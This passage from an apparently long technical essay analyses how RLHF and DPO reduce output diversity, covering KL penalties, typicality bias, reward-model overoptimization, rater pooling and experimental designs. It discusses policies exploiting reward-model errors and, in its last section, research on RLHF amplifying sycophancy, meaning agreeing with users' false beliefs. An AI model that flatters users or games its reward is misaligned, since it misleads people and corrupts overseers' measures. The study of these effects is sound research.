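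Slocum and colleagues also blame the penalty, but their more careful argument is that a single weight, β, controls both the pull toward the reference policy and the strength of the entropy term. A developer may want a small β so that the reward can overcome the reference policy's unwanted behavior, but a small β also weakens the entropy term, and the majority's response comes to dominate. They therefore split the penalty in two so that each part can be weighted separately.

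### Reward gaps, rare responses and forward KL

GX-Chen and colleagues find that, in common settings, even a perfectly trained model would often not be diverse. Part of their explanation is that the ratio between two responses' probabilities grows exponentially with the gap in their rewards. With β = 0.001, which they describe as common, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better response more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other if the reference policy favours neither. That β is a tenth of the lowest value Slocum and colleagues report for RLHF and DPO, but the reward gap is also small, equivalent to a preference of about 52.5% for the better response.

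Responses with equal rewards keep their original odds at any β. When both the rewards and the original probabilities differ, the outcome depends on whether the reward or the reference policy has the stronger effect, as this table for the grieving user shows. In each case, 60% of raters prefer the secular reply.

| β | Reference gives secular reply 5% | Reference gives it 50% | Reference gives it 95% |
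|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 60% | 97% |
| 0.2 | 29% | 88% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 75% | 98% | 99.9% |
| 0.05 | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

In the first column, the two replies become equally likely at a β of about 0.14. GX-Chen and colleagues give the general rule for finding this crossing point. In a simulation with two good responses, one scoring higher and the other more common under the reference policy, the rule gave a crossing at 0.132, and the trained policy switched from one response to the other between 0.15 and 0.10.

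Stronger optimization can therefore increase variety before it reduces it. In that same column, the split between secular and religious replies is 7–93 at β = 1, 50–50 at 0.14 and 99–1 at 0.05. An experimenter who compared only β = 0.2 and β = 0.1 would find similar amounts of variety, at 29–71 and 75–25, and could miss that the majority had switched from religious to secular replies. Measuring the effect of optimization requires testing several values of β and recording the share of each viewpoint.

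GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to produce a random number that was either 1 or 2. Either answer earned a reward of 1 if the format was right. In all but one of the runs, across several values of β, the model ended up giving a single number, usually 1, which it had already favoured before training. With equal rewards, the exact optimum keeps the original odds between 1 and 2, so it can't explain the runs that settled on 2. It explains those that settled on 1 only if the model hardly ever produced 2 before training. In many of these runs, training probably didn't reach the optimum.

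A common suggestion for preserving variety is to reverse the penalty. The usual one, KL(π ‖ π₀), is known as reverse KL, and swapping the two policies gives forward KL. The suggestion comes from statistics, where someone fitting a single bell curve to data with two peaks finds that reverse KL settles on one peak and forward KL stretches to cover both. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that this happens because a bell curve can't have two peaks. A language model can represent many peaks at once, so what matters is whether the optimum itself has more than one. With a forward KL penalty, the optimum is:

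π(y | x) = β · π₀(y | x) / (Λ − r(x, y))

Here Λ is a number larger than the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Responses with equal rewards again keep the same odds relative to each other as under the reference policy. The best response still gets nearly all the probability when β is small. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) includes a proof that the other responses together have probability at most β · (1 − π₀(best))/Δ, where Δ is the gap between the best reward and the second-best.

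The majority's response takes over much more slowly under forward KL, though. For the 80–20 majority with an even reference policy, the forward KL penalty at β = 0.1 leaves the minority's response with a probability of 3.5%, compared with 0.0001% under the usual penalty. At β = 0.01, the minority's response still has about 0.4%. Forward KL also doesn't match the raters at β = 1, where it gives the majority's response 76% instead of 80%. Xiao and colleagues had made the same point about alternatives to the usual penalty in general.

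Comparing the penalties at equal β overstates forward KL's advantage. With only two responses, each average reward corresponds to exactly one split, so neither penalty can preserve more of the minority's response without giving up reward. The usual penalty produces the same 96.5–3.5 split at a β of about 0.42. Forward KL could have a real advantage only with three or more responses, or through the way training proceeds.

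Experiments on reasoning problems have given mixed results on forward KL. GX-Chen and colleagues report that forward KL did not prevent collapse by itself. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, argue that researchers have focused too much on reverse KL and that a better choice of divergence can produce more diverse reasoning models. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports that a small Qwen model did better at maths with reverse KL, probably because forward KL kept its outputs too random. These experiments reward correct answers, so they don't show how forward KL would affect a minority's viewpoint.

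### A shared taste for familiar text

So far the raters' preferences have been about the content of the responses. Raters may also prefer text that resembles what they have read before. *Verbalized Sampling*, a paper on a prompting method for getting varied answers from tuned models, calls this tendency typicality bias (Zhang et al., 2025, a different team from the one behind the five-country survey).

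The effect on training follows from the exact optimum. Familiar text is roughly text to which a language model gives a high probability, so the bias adds α · log π₀(y | x) to the reward, where α measures how strong the taste is. Putting the enlarged reward into the formula gives:

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp([r(x, y) + α · log π₀(y | x)]/β) = π₀(y | x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

The reference policy's probabilities are now raised to a power above one. If raters like two responses equally in every other respect, the optimal policy increases the odds of the one the reference policy already favored, instead of preserving the reference policy's odds.

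Even a very weak bias toward more probable responses can magnify a majority. With α = 0.1, raters would choose a response that is twice as probable as its rival only 51.7% of the time, a bias few studies would detect. But at β = 0.1, the reference policy's odds are raised to the power of 2, so a 60–40 split becomes 69–31. With α = 0.5 and the same β, raters would choose the more probable response 58.6% of the time, the power would be 6, and 60–40 would become 92–8.

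To estimate the bias, researchers need pairs of responses that differ in familiarity but not in quality. According to Skobelev and colleagues, *Verbalized Sampling* used responses matched on correctness and found that annotators still tended to favour the ones that base models rated more likely. With pairs like these, α is the slope in a logistic regression of the annotators' choices on the difference in the responses' log-probabilities.

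Responses matched on correctness can still differ in other ways. Probable text is often clearer and more fluent, and it is reasonable to prefer clear writing. Length could distort the estimate in the other direction, because longer responses have lower probabilities and raters may like the extra detail. The derivation also assumes that raters' tastes follow the reference policy, whereas the evidence concerns base models. If SFT has changed the model a lot, the extra power applies to the base model's probabilities, not the reference policy's.

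*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) fairly describes typicality bias as a cause of collapse in the data, "not purely algorithmic". But how much collapse the bias causes depends on α/β, so the training objective matters as much as the labels. At β = 1, an α of 0.1 would raise the reference policy only to the power 1.1.

Typicality bias can occur even when raters agree. If every rater shares a taste for typical text, asking them again will produce the same answers, and splitting them into groups will produce the same reward for each group. But lowering β strengthens the effect, so in an experiment that varies β, it will look like the sharpening of a majority opinion.

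It can even create the appearance of a majority. Suppose the reference policy gives the grieving user one stock secular reply half the time, and ten different religious replies 5% of the time each. No rater cares whether the reply is religious, but all prefer familiar text, with α = 0.1. Since the secular reply is ten times as probable as any religious one, it wins 56% of comparisons. At β = 0.1, the exact optimum gives the secular reply 91% of the time, and the ten religious replies share the remaining 9%. An analyst who saw the labels would probably conclude that raters lean slightly secular. Comparing secular and religious replies that are equally probable under the reference policy would expose the mistake, because the preference would disappear.

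## Checking for overoptimization and for training that misses its own optimum

In the calculations so far, we assumed that the learned reward captures the raters' pooled preferences and that training reaches the exact optimum. Either assumption can fail in real training, and people tend to call both failures too much optimization.

Suppose a tuned model gives the grieving user the secular reply 99% of the time. The exact optimum might be that one-sided, because a small β turns a modest majority into near-certainty. In that case, a larger β would fix the problem. Or the reward model might have overrated secular replies and the policy learned to exploit the mistake, which a better reward model would fix. Or the optimum might be more balanced and training failed to reach it, which a different training procedure would fix.

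### Errors in the learned reward

Overoptimization, in the strict sense, means that the learned reward keeps rising while what it was meant to measure levels off or falls. Testing for this with people is expensive because it takes many new judgments at every level of optimization. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and scored the results with both reward models.

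The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve d · (a − b · log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. Larger proxies and more training data both reduced the damage. Random noise in the proxy would make the gold score lag behind the proxy score but, under simple assumptions about the noise, would not make the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues therefore blame the fall mainly on responses unlike those the proxy had learned from. For example, a proxy trained on data where longer answers were better may keep rewarding length after added length has stopped helping.

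There was only one gold model, so no raters disagreed, and pooling can't explain the fall.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which used GPT-4's verdicts as the gold standard, reports that the same curve fits DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They find that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the smaller of two quantities, the KL budget and the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By this rule, 500 times as much data raises the useful KL budget by only about 6 units, since log 500 is 6.2. The square-root form fits extremely well, though a plain logarithm fits about equally well for their smallest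 proxy.

Overoptimization can occur even when training reaches its optimum. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) works through a model with five possible outputs, where the optimal policy can be calculated exactly. When the proxy overrates two rare, bad outputs, the true reward rises to about 0.67 as optimization gets stronger, then drops to 0.40. When the proxy's largest error is on an output that is already common, the true reward falls from the start.

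It is much less clear how much overoptimization contributes to homogenization, because these experiments measure the quality of responses, not their variety. The formula for the exact optimum gives a partial answer. An error that raises two replies' rewards equally, such as a length bonus when both are long, does not change the odds between them, so errors can remove a viewpoint only if they favour one side.

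A viewpoint can also disappear long before overoptimization sets in. Moving the grieving user's replies from 50–50 to 98–2 takes a KL divergence of only 0.6, and removing the religious reply completely takes 0.69. Gao and colleagues went up to about 10 with best-of-n sampling, which keeps whichever of n responses the proxy scores highest. A developer could therefore stop well before the gold score peaks and still have lost every religious reply. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that ordinary training metrics can miss a collapse entirely. Reward improves, KL levels off and each output looks good by itself, so only a measure of the whole distribution shows the problem.

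### Training that ends somewhere else

A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one should not reduce variety among correct answers. Because they all have the same reward, the exact optimum keeps their relative probabilities from the base model. As β approaches zero, the optimum approaches the base model with its wrong answers filtered out. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows how training can still collapse.

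The demonstration uses sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and counts a sequence as correct if its first and last symbols match. Of the 27 possible sequences, 9 are correct. The policy's choice of last symbol depends only on the middle one, so it can't represent the filtered base model. Dymetman trained it with exact gradients, which rules out sampling error. At β = 0.2, 97% of the probability was on 000, 111 and 222, which the policy can produce by copying the previous symbol. At β = 0.1, 97% was on 000 alone.

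Dymetman attributes the collapse to the policy's limits. Those limits explain why six of the nine correct sequences nearly vanished, but not why the other three were reduced to one. A policy that picks its first symbol freely and copies it twice is also always correct, and it can stay closer to the base model than one that always produces 000, so it scores higher on the training objective. The handicapped policy could have kept all three sequences, but training failed to find that solution.

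Even when the policy could represent the filtered base model, exact gradient ascent still collapsed when β was small. Early in training, the gradient towards correct answers was so steep that the policy ended up near a single sequence. Starting from a solution for a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse. Large language models can represent far more than this toy policy, so the path training takes may matter more for them than the limits of what they can represent, but we can't tell from a 27-sequence example.

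*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* describes what such a route looks like when training maximizes average reward with no KL penalty. Let A(y) be the advantage of response y, meaning its reward minus the policy's current average reward. If each response has its own adjustable score and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities, gradient ascent changes the log-odds between responses a and b at the rate:

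d/dt log[π(a)/π(b)] = π(a) · A(a) − π(b) · A(b)

The probabilities on the right-hand side create a feedback loop. If two responses are equally good and better than average, training reinforces the more common one more strongly, which makes it even more common.

For example, suppose a policy produces response a 30% of the time, b 20% and c 50%, with a reward of 1 for a and b and 0 for c. If training follows the equation until c falls to 1%, a rises to about 82% and b falls to about 17%. Because a and b have the same reward, the exact optimum with a KL penalty would keep them at 3 to 2 for any β, which gives 59% and 40% when c is at 1%.

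The study overstates what the equation implies when it calls this collapse inevitable and the growth in the odds exponential. As the probability of c approaches zero, the average reward approaches 1 and the advantages of a and b approach zero, so the odds between them keep growing but more and more slowly. If all three responses had the same reward, their probabilities would not change. A KL penalty changes the objective and adds a term that pulls the odds back towards the exact optimum, contrary to the study's claim that the equation holds regardless of KL regularization.

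The effect appeared in one of the study's experiments, in which a policy moved through a grid to either of two equally rewarded endpoints, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. Choosing among the paths at random would lead to the first endpoint 83% of the time. The trained policy went there almost every time, even with a bonus for randomness. A viewpoint that people can phrase in many ways may have a similar advantage over one with few phrasings.

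Sometimes the code optimizes a slightly different objective from the stated one. Many developers clip extreme values of the KL term to keep training stable, and *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) shows that this introduces an error that more data does not remove. The error is largest when the policy often produces responses whose probabilities have changed enormously, as a collapsing policy might.

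Long training can also destroy performance that it had earlier improved. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* reports sudden drops in accuracy on competition maths problems, late in apparently successful runs, for two families of models and five training recipes. Two of the recipes included a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. An automatic checker marked the answers, so errors in a learned reward model can't have caused the drops. The study links them to models losing alternative ways of solving problems. Overfitting to the training problems could also explain them, but reaching the optimum more exactly would not by itself make a model worse at the task it trains on.

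### Three checks

The most direct check is to compare the trained policy with the exact optimum, which is easy for questions with a few fixed answers. An experimenter records the reference policy's probability and the learned reward for each answer, then calculates the optimum from the formula. With an even reference policy, a reward gap of 0.41 and β = 0.1, the majority's answer should get about 98% of the probability. A trained model at 80% hasn't reached its optimum, and one at 99.9% has gone past it. Answers with equal rewards make a particularly clean test, because training shouldn't change their relative odds. GX-Chen and colleagues' random-number model failed this test in the runs that settled on 2.

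For longer responses, the optimum can be approximated by reweighting samples from the reference policy. Aouad and colleagues drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts and weighted each response in proportion to exp(r/β). A viewpoint's share at the optimum is then the total weight of the responses that express it. But reweighting 8,192 samples cannot represent a policy whose KL divergence from the reference exceeds log 8,192, or about 9 nats. At small β, a handful of responses may also carry nearly all the weight, so the estimated shares depend on which responses were sampled. Repeating the calculation on each half of the samples would show this dependence.

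DPO derives the reward from the policy itself, so every DPO-trained policy is by definition the exact optimum of its own implied reward. Comparing the policy with the optimum is therefore informative only if the experimenter fits a separate reward model to the same data.

A policy that matches its optimum can still exploit errors in the reward, as in the five-output model. To check for this, the experimenter plots the learned reward and a held-out reward against KL divergence. The held-out reward can come from new judgments or from a reward model trained on other judgments by the same population. If the learned reward rises while the held-out reward falls, the policy has overoptimized. The plot should also include the share of each viewpoint. If a minority viewpoint's share collapses while both rewards are still rising, overoptimization isn't the cause.

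The curves are only comparable within one training method. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence from the initial model than best-of-n sampling did to achieve similar gains. In their reinforcement learning runs, the KL penalty changed how far the model moved from its starting point but not its gold score at a given distance, so the penalty acted much like early stopping. They warn that the penalty result may depend heavily on their training settings.

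If the rewards do diverge, the remaining check is to collect fresh labels, retrain the reward model and tune again from the same reference policy with the same β. If a missing viewpoint then reappears, a reward error probably removed it; otherwise, the result points to sharpening, pooling or the training procedure.

Fresh labels on the original pairs correct mistakes caused by too few judgments. Labels on the tuned model's own outputs also correct mistakes about unfamiliar text, which Gao and colleagues consider the main cause of the fall. But labeling those outputs changes which responses the raters compare, and that alone can reorder a pooled reward even when it contains no mistakes. Collecting both kinds of labels, with the mix of raters unchanged, shows which change brought the viewpoint back.

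### When pooling looks like overoptimization

These checks depend on what the held-out reward measures. Even with unlimited data, a pooled reward can differ from the average value of a response to its users. If the held-out reward measures that average, as many people would choose, the difference can look exactly like overoptimization.

In the college chatbot example, suppose there are three possible replies. One explains the Pell Grant, one describes campus visits and one is useless. The grant reply is worth 1 to 18% of customers, and the campus reply is worth 0.1 to the other 82%. Each group values the other two replies at 0. Customers choose a reply worth 1 over one worth 0 99% of the time, choose a reply worth 0.1 over one worth 0 62% of the time, and pick at random between two replies worth 0. If customers compare every pair equally often, the best-fitting pooled rewards are about 0.41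 for the campus reply, 0.36 for the grant reply and 0 for the useless one. The table gives the exact optimum when the reference policy produces each reply a third of the time.

| Policy | Share of grant reply | Wins against reference policy | Average value to customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 33% | 50.0% | 0.087 |
| β = 1 | 36% | 50.8% | 0.097 |
| β = 0.1 | 38% | 53.2% | 0.118 |
| β = 0.05 | 28% | 53.4% | 0.109 |
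| β = 0.01 | 1% | 53.7% | 0.083 |

Average value rises, peaks and falls below its starting point, while the learned reward climbs throughout. Plotted against KL, these curves have the shape that Gao and colleagues found. Yet the policy is exactly optimal, and the reward model fits the judgments without error, so new labels would produce the same reward. Average value rises as optimization removes the useless reply, which helps everyone, and then falls as it replaces the grant reply with one that a large majority likes slightly better.

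Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how bad this can get. They define distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the trained policy's average value. Values run from 0 to 1, and each rater follows a Bradley-Terry model with their own values multiplied by a consistency factor, which is 5 for the customers above. (They call this factor β, but it is unrelated to the KL coefficient.) If each rater makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about half the consistency factor, or about 2.5 for these customers, however many raters there are. This is because the logistic curve flattens, so a customer who values the grant reply ten times as much as another customer values the campus reply is far less than ten times as decisive in the comparisons.

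They also prove that standard RLHF can do much worse than this limit, with a distortion that grows exponentially in the consistency factor. A small version of their three-response construction shows how. Suppose 97.5% of raters value response c at 1, a at 0.2 and b at 0, while the other 2.5% value only b, at 1. Nearly all comparisons involve c, which beats each of the others about 97% of the time. But because a few raters strongly prefer b, it wins 3.1% of its comparisons with c, while a wins 3.0%. The fitted reward therefore puts b slightly above a, although a would win 71% of direct comparisons between them. If the reference policy almost never produces c, only a and b are available, and strong optimization selects b. The average value of b is 0.025, about an eighth of a's.

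The example works only because raters mostly compared a response that the model hardly ever gives. Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the compared responses come from the reference policy. In a follow-up, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues answer this question for RLHF with clipped rewards. When the compared responses come from the reference policy, the method's distortion grows only in proportion to the consistency factor, which is the best possible up to a constant. When they come from a different distribution, distortion also grows with the logarithm of how much more or less common a response is in the comparisons than in the reference policy.

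So the exponential loss results from the data, and developers can mostly avoid it by asking raters to compare samples from the model they are about to tune. Reusing a public dataset of other models' responses is riskier. The milder loss in the table remains in either case, because its reference policy gives all three replies equally often and raters see them equally often.

An experimenter can tell this loss from overoptimization by plotting both win rate with fresh raters and average value on held-out data. Exact pooled rewards rank responses by Borda count, so lowering β can't reduce the exact optimum's win rate, provided that the competing responses come from the same distribution as in the training comparisons. In the table, the win rate rises all the way to β = 0.01. If the win rate falls, either the reward contains errors or training has missed the exact optimum. If the win rate holds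 up while average value falls, the pooled reward is measuring what it was built to measure, but that is the wrong quantity. Ordinary comparisons don't reveal average value, so it has to come from simulated raters with known values or from asking people how much each reply is worth to them.

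## Crossing the two causes in one experiment

A developer can pool the raters or keep their groups apart, and can then maximize the resulting reward weakly or strongly, which gives four versions of the same training run. If all four start from one SFT checkpoint and use the same prompts and judgments, comparing them shows what pooling does at each strength of optimization, and what optimization does with each kind of reward. Experiments that change only the reward or only β show just some of these effects, and their results can be badly misleading.

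### Four versions of one training run

Take the divided population from earlier, in which 70% of raters favour response A, 30% favour B, and everyone picks their favourite 90% of the time. A wins 66% of the pooled judgments, so the pooled reward gap is log(66/34), or 0.66. Each group's own reward has a much larger gap, log(90/10) = 2.20, and the two groups' gaps point in opposite directions. The reference policy gives A and B equally often. For the versions with separate rewards, the experimenter tunes one model per group, then takes 70% of the answers from the majority's model and 30% from the minority's. At the exact optimum, B makes up this share of all answers:

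| | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One pooled reward | 34% | 0.13% |
| A separate reward for each group | 34% | 30% |

At β = 1, each group's model reproduces its group's 90–10 split. B's share of the mixture is then 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 90% = 34%, the same as in the pooled model. At β = 0.1, each group's model gives its group's favourite practically every time, so B's share of the mixture is 30%, the share of raters in the group that prefers it, while the pooled model almost never gives B.

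Pooling alone therefore does not reduce B's share, and strong optimization alone reduces it by 4 points, but together they reduce it by 34. The other 30 points are the interaction, the part of a change that appears only when both causes are present. Removing either cause restores most or all of B's share, which returns to 34% if the developer keeps the pooled reward and raises β to 1, and to 30% if the developer keeps β at 0.1 and separates the groups. Someone who tried only one of these fixes would see the minority's answer come back and could easily conclude that they had found the only cause.

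Separate rewards help only if the groups stay separate during optimization. If a developer fits the two rewards and then averages them, weighted 70 to 30, into a single reward for tuning, the gap is 0.4 × 2.20 = 0.88, which is larger than the pooled gap of 0.66. At β = 0.1, B's share then falls to 0.015%, which is lower than if the groups had never been separated.

### Why percentages of blame mislead

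In this example, the percentage of the loss that each cause explains depends on which cause is introduced first. With separate rewards at β = 1, B has 34%. Pooling the raters leaves B at 34%, and strengthening the optimization then lowers it to 0.13%, so optimization accounts for the whole loss. In the other order, stronger optimization lowers B from 34% to 30% and pooling then lowers it to 0.13%, so pooling accounts for 88% of the loss. Averaging over the two orders, as the Shapley value from game theory does, assigns 56% to optimization and 44% to pooling. This is a consistent way to divide the loss, but it doesn't help decide which cause to fix, because fixing either one recovers nearly the whole loss.

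The measured interaction also depends on the scale, as the comparison of training stages did. If each cause divides B's odds by 4, B falls from 50% to 20% with either one and to 5.9% with both. There is no interaction in log-odds, but in percentage points each cause removes 30 alone and the two together remove only 44, so each seems to weaken the other's effect. The interaction in the 70–30 population is large on both scales (88% of the loss in points and 97% in log-odds), which makes it harder to dismiss as a by-product of the units. Even so, publishing all four cells is safer than publishing a single percentage.

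Pooling can also do harm by itself on some measures. The table below adds two outcomes. The first is how often B's supporters get B if each user uses their own group's model. The second comes from the earlier example with three responses, where the pooled reward ranked the favourite of 40% of raters last.

| Outcome | Separate, β = 1 | Pooled, β = 1 | Separate, β = 0.1 | Pooled, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
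| B's share of all answers | 34% | 34% | 30% | 0.13% |
| How often B's supporters get B | 90% | 34% | 100% | 0.13% |
| Share of the minority's favourite among three responses | 32% | 25% | 40% | 0.4% |

In the second row, the minority loses 56 points to pooling even at β = 1, and strong optimization helps them as long as they have their own reward. The third row shows a milder version of the same pattern. So pooling is harmless under weak optimization if we look only at B's overall share and there are two responses, but not if we consider who receives B or add a compromise response.

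### Keeping the comparison fair

Separating the groups bases each reward on fewer judgments, and a noisy reward can preserve variety by accident. Suppose a group contributes five judgments on a question. If its members are a random sample of the population, there is still a 22% chance that most of the five will favour B. The experiment therefore needs the random-split control again, this time with a model tuned for each random group. With plenty of data, the control should match the pooled model, so if B survives in the control, the cause is noise.

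Holding optimization strength fixed is also difficult, because it can mean matching either β or the KL divergence from the reference policy. At β = 1, each group's model has a KL divergence of 0.37, while the pooled model's is only 0.05, because the groups' reward gaps are larger. If every model is instead matched at a KL of 0.05, each group's model gives the group's favourite only 66% of the time, and B's share of the mixture is 44%. Pooling alone then lowers B's share by 10 percentage points, whereas it has no effect on that share when β is matched. Matching β is the right comparison for a developer who plans to change only the reward, while matching KL compares models that have moved equally far from the reference policy. I see no reason to prefer one in general, so a full test should include both.

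The reference policy will rarely be as evenly split between the two viewpoints as it is here. Running the whole experiment twice, with the majority and minority viewpoints swapped, keeps the model's original leaning from being mistaken for an effect of the raters. The checks for reward errors and for training that misses its optimum also apply to each cell, because a failure in only one cell would look like an interaction between the two causes.

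### Sweeps and matched populations

Two settings of β can reveal an interaction, but testing the formula behind it requires freezing the rewards and tuning at several values of β. With the pooled reward, B's share should fall from 34% at β = 1 to 21% at 0.5, 3.5% at 0.2 and 0.13% at 0.1. Its log-odds, plotted against 1/β, should form a straight line with a slope of −0.66. With separate rewards, B's share should drop to about 30% by β = 0.5 and stay there as β decreases further.

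Best-of-n sampling allows the same experiment without training, so failed training can't explain the result. Under the pooled reward, B is selected only if all n draws are B. Its share is 50% at n = 1, 6% at n = 4 and 0.4% at n = 8, compared with 30% at n = 8 under separate rewards. But best-of-n uses only the order of the rewards, not their size, so B's share falls equally fast whether the majority is 51% or 99%. This method therefore can't test whether B survives longer when raters are closely split.

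A sharper test keeps A's pooled share of judgments at 66% while varying the size of the minority group and the consistency of the raters. The smaller the minority, the less consistent all raters must be to keep the share at 66%.

| Favour A / favour B | Pick their favourite | B's share, pooled, β = 0.1 | B's share, separate, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 66% | 0.13% | 0.13% |
| 90 / 10 | 70% | 0.13% | 10% |
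| 80 / 20 | 77% | 0.13% | 20% |
| 70 / 30 | 90% | 0.13% | 30% |
| 66 / 34 | 100% | 0.13% | 34% |

The pooled column can't change, because the anonymous labels are statistically the same in every row. The separate column should track the size of the minority. At β = 1, both columns would be 34% in every row. Few rival explanations predict this pattern. For instance, if separate rewards helped only because they were noisier, they would also help in the top row. The test is easy to run with simulated raters, but with real people, researchers would need repeated judgments to identify which questions belong in which row.

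The experimenter can also compare contested prompts with agreed ones. In the ideal case, collapse should be slower where raters disagree, because the pooled gap is smaller. If every rater picks A 90% of the time, the gap is 2.20, and B falls below 1% once β drops under 0.48. On the contested 70–30 prompt, the gap is only 0.66, and B stays above 1% until β reaches 0.14. Real reward models may not show this difference, because those trained on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 barely distinguished disputed pairs from agreed ones.

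*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) is the nearest thing to a direct test. Each response ended with a signature whose first name was coded for both gender and race, and 60 simulated raters, in three classes of 20, judged pairs of responses. The average bias was about equally strong for both attributes. All three classes favoured woman-coded names, but one class leaned against black-coded names, which made race the contested attribute. The small reference model used woman-coded names about half the time, and likewise black-coded names. After DPO with the pooled judgments, it used woman-coded names 96% of the time and black-coded names 99% of the time. An 8-billion-parameter model ended at 97% and 99%.

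Collapse was no slower on the contested attribute, but the experiment was a weak test of whether disagreement slows it. On pairs that differed only in the name, the black-coded side won about 67% of the time (log-odds of 0.70). At β = 0.1, the exact optimum for that preference is already 99.9%, and the optimum for a stronger agreed preference is barely higher, so the difference between 96% and 99% must come from how far training got. Race was also the contested attribute in every run, so any difference in how easily a model learns the two kinds of name would look like an effect of disagreement. Repeating the experiment at β = 0.5 and β = 1, with gender contested in half the runs, would fix both problems.

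Another result in the same paper suggests that the second problem is serious. MultiPref's real raters preferred longer responses and responses with Markdown formatting by nearly identical margins (log-odds of 0.99 and 0.98). DPO made the small model's answers a third longer but raised its use of Markdown by less than the uncertainty between runs. Because DPO amplified these two preferences unequally, contested and agreed prompts need to match in subject and style as well as in vote totals.

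Ferrara and colleagues come close to filling the cell with separate rewards and strong optimization. They tested EM-DPO, which infers types of rater from the judgments, trains a policy for each type and mixes the policies. The method never recovered the true classes of rater, and put 54 to 58 of the 60 raters into one type. Its mixture still used black-coded names 70% of the time, close to the two thirds that separate policies for the true classes would give if sampled in proportion, but the 95% interval was 16 points either way. Because the researchers had created the classes themselves, they could have filled the cell properly by training one policy on each class. Repeating everything at a larger β would have completed the design.

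### Reward bias and its amplification in sycophancy

Sycophancy, in the sense used here, is a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. It has little to do with minority viewpoints, but research on it offers the clearest example of how to separate a bias in the reward from what optimization does to that bias. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, take the reward as given and derive how tuning changes any measurable feature of the responses. Let g be the feature's value for each response, for example 1 if the response agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't. With their β inverted to match the convention here, the exact optimum satisfies:

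average of g after tuning − average of g before = Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / Z

The covariance and the normalizer Z both use responses drawn from the reference policy. Tuning increases a feature exactly when responses with that feature tend to have a larger exp(r/β). For a yes-or-no feature, the identity becomes:

change in share = p(1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the feature's share before tuning, m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) among responses that have the feature, and m₀ is the average among those that don't. The formula reproduces the pooled cells above. If B's reward is 0, A's is 0.66 and β = 1, then m₁ = 1 for B, m₀ = 1.94 and Z = 1.47. B's share therefore changes by 0.25 × (−0.94)/1.47 = −0.16, from 50% to 34%.

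An experimenter can use this without tuning a model, by sampling responses from the reference policy, scoring them with the frozen reward and comparing m₁ with m₀. The sign of the difference gives the direction in which optimization will push. Because of the factor p(1 − p), a model that almost always gives the same kind of response will change little at first.

When optimization is weak, the change is roughly the covariance between g and the reward itself, divided by β. Its direction then depends only on which kind of response has the higher average reward. Under strong optimization, a few responses with exceptionally high rewards can reverse that direction. Suppose half the reference policy's responses agree with the user and all have a reward of 1, while the other half correct the user and have a reward of 2 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. Agreement has the higher average reward, 1 against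 0.2. At β = 1, it rises from 50% to 62% of responses, but it is only 54% at β = 0.5 and below 0.1% at β = 0.1, where nearly all responses are corrections with a reward of 2. Shapira and colleagues prove that such reversals can happen in general. An experimenter therefore can't safely use a viewpoint's average reward to predict whether it will become more or less common at the small β developers actually use.

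They also trace the average gap back to the raters. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the population's preferences exactly, the average reward gap between agreeing and correcting responses equals the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing one, taken over pairs that contain one of each. A developer who checks preference data by counting how often one side wins could therefore be wrong about whether weak optimization will increase or reduce agreement. Suppose four in five agreeing responses beat a correction 70% of the time, and the remaining fifth win only 2% of the time. Agreement wins 56% of comparisons, but its average log-odds is about −0.1, so weak optimization will reduce agreement.

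The experiments used factual questions to which a user had added a wrong guess, such as that unused muscle turns into fat, or an unjustified "Are you sure?". For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, and this fraction was similar for three reward models of 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. The researchers then used a reward model for best-of-n sampling from a different language model. As n rose, sycophancy increased on the prompts where agreeing responses had the higher average reward and decreased on those where correcting responses did.

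This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the measured bias has one weakness. The researchers produced the two kinds of response with different system prompts, one telling the model to support the user and the other to be accurate. The reward models may therefore partly have favoured a warmer or more confident style, and the study did not control for length or sentiment. The researchers also report that a checkpoint tuned by reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than its SFT model. That comparison is weaker because they did not vary the reward or the penalty used in training.

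In the four-cell design, all of this belongs to the pooled row. The theory covers every strength of optimization in that row, and the best-of-n runs test it, but the study has no separate rewards for groups of raters. Adding them would take fairly little effort. Scoring the same responses with each group's reward and applying the identity would forecast the results in all four cells before any tuning.

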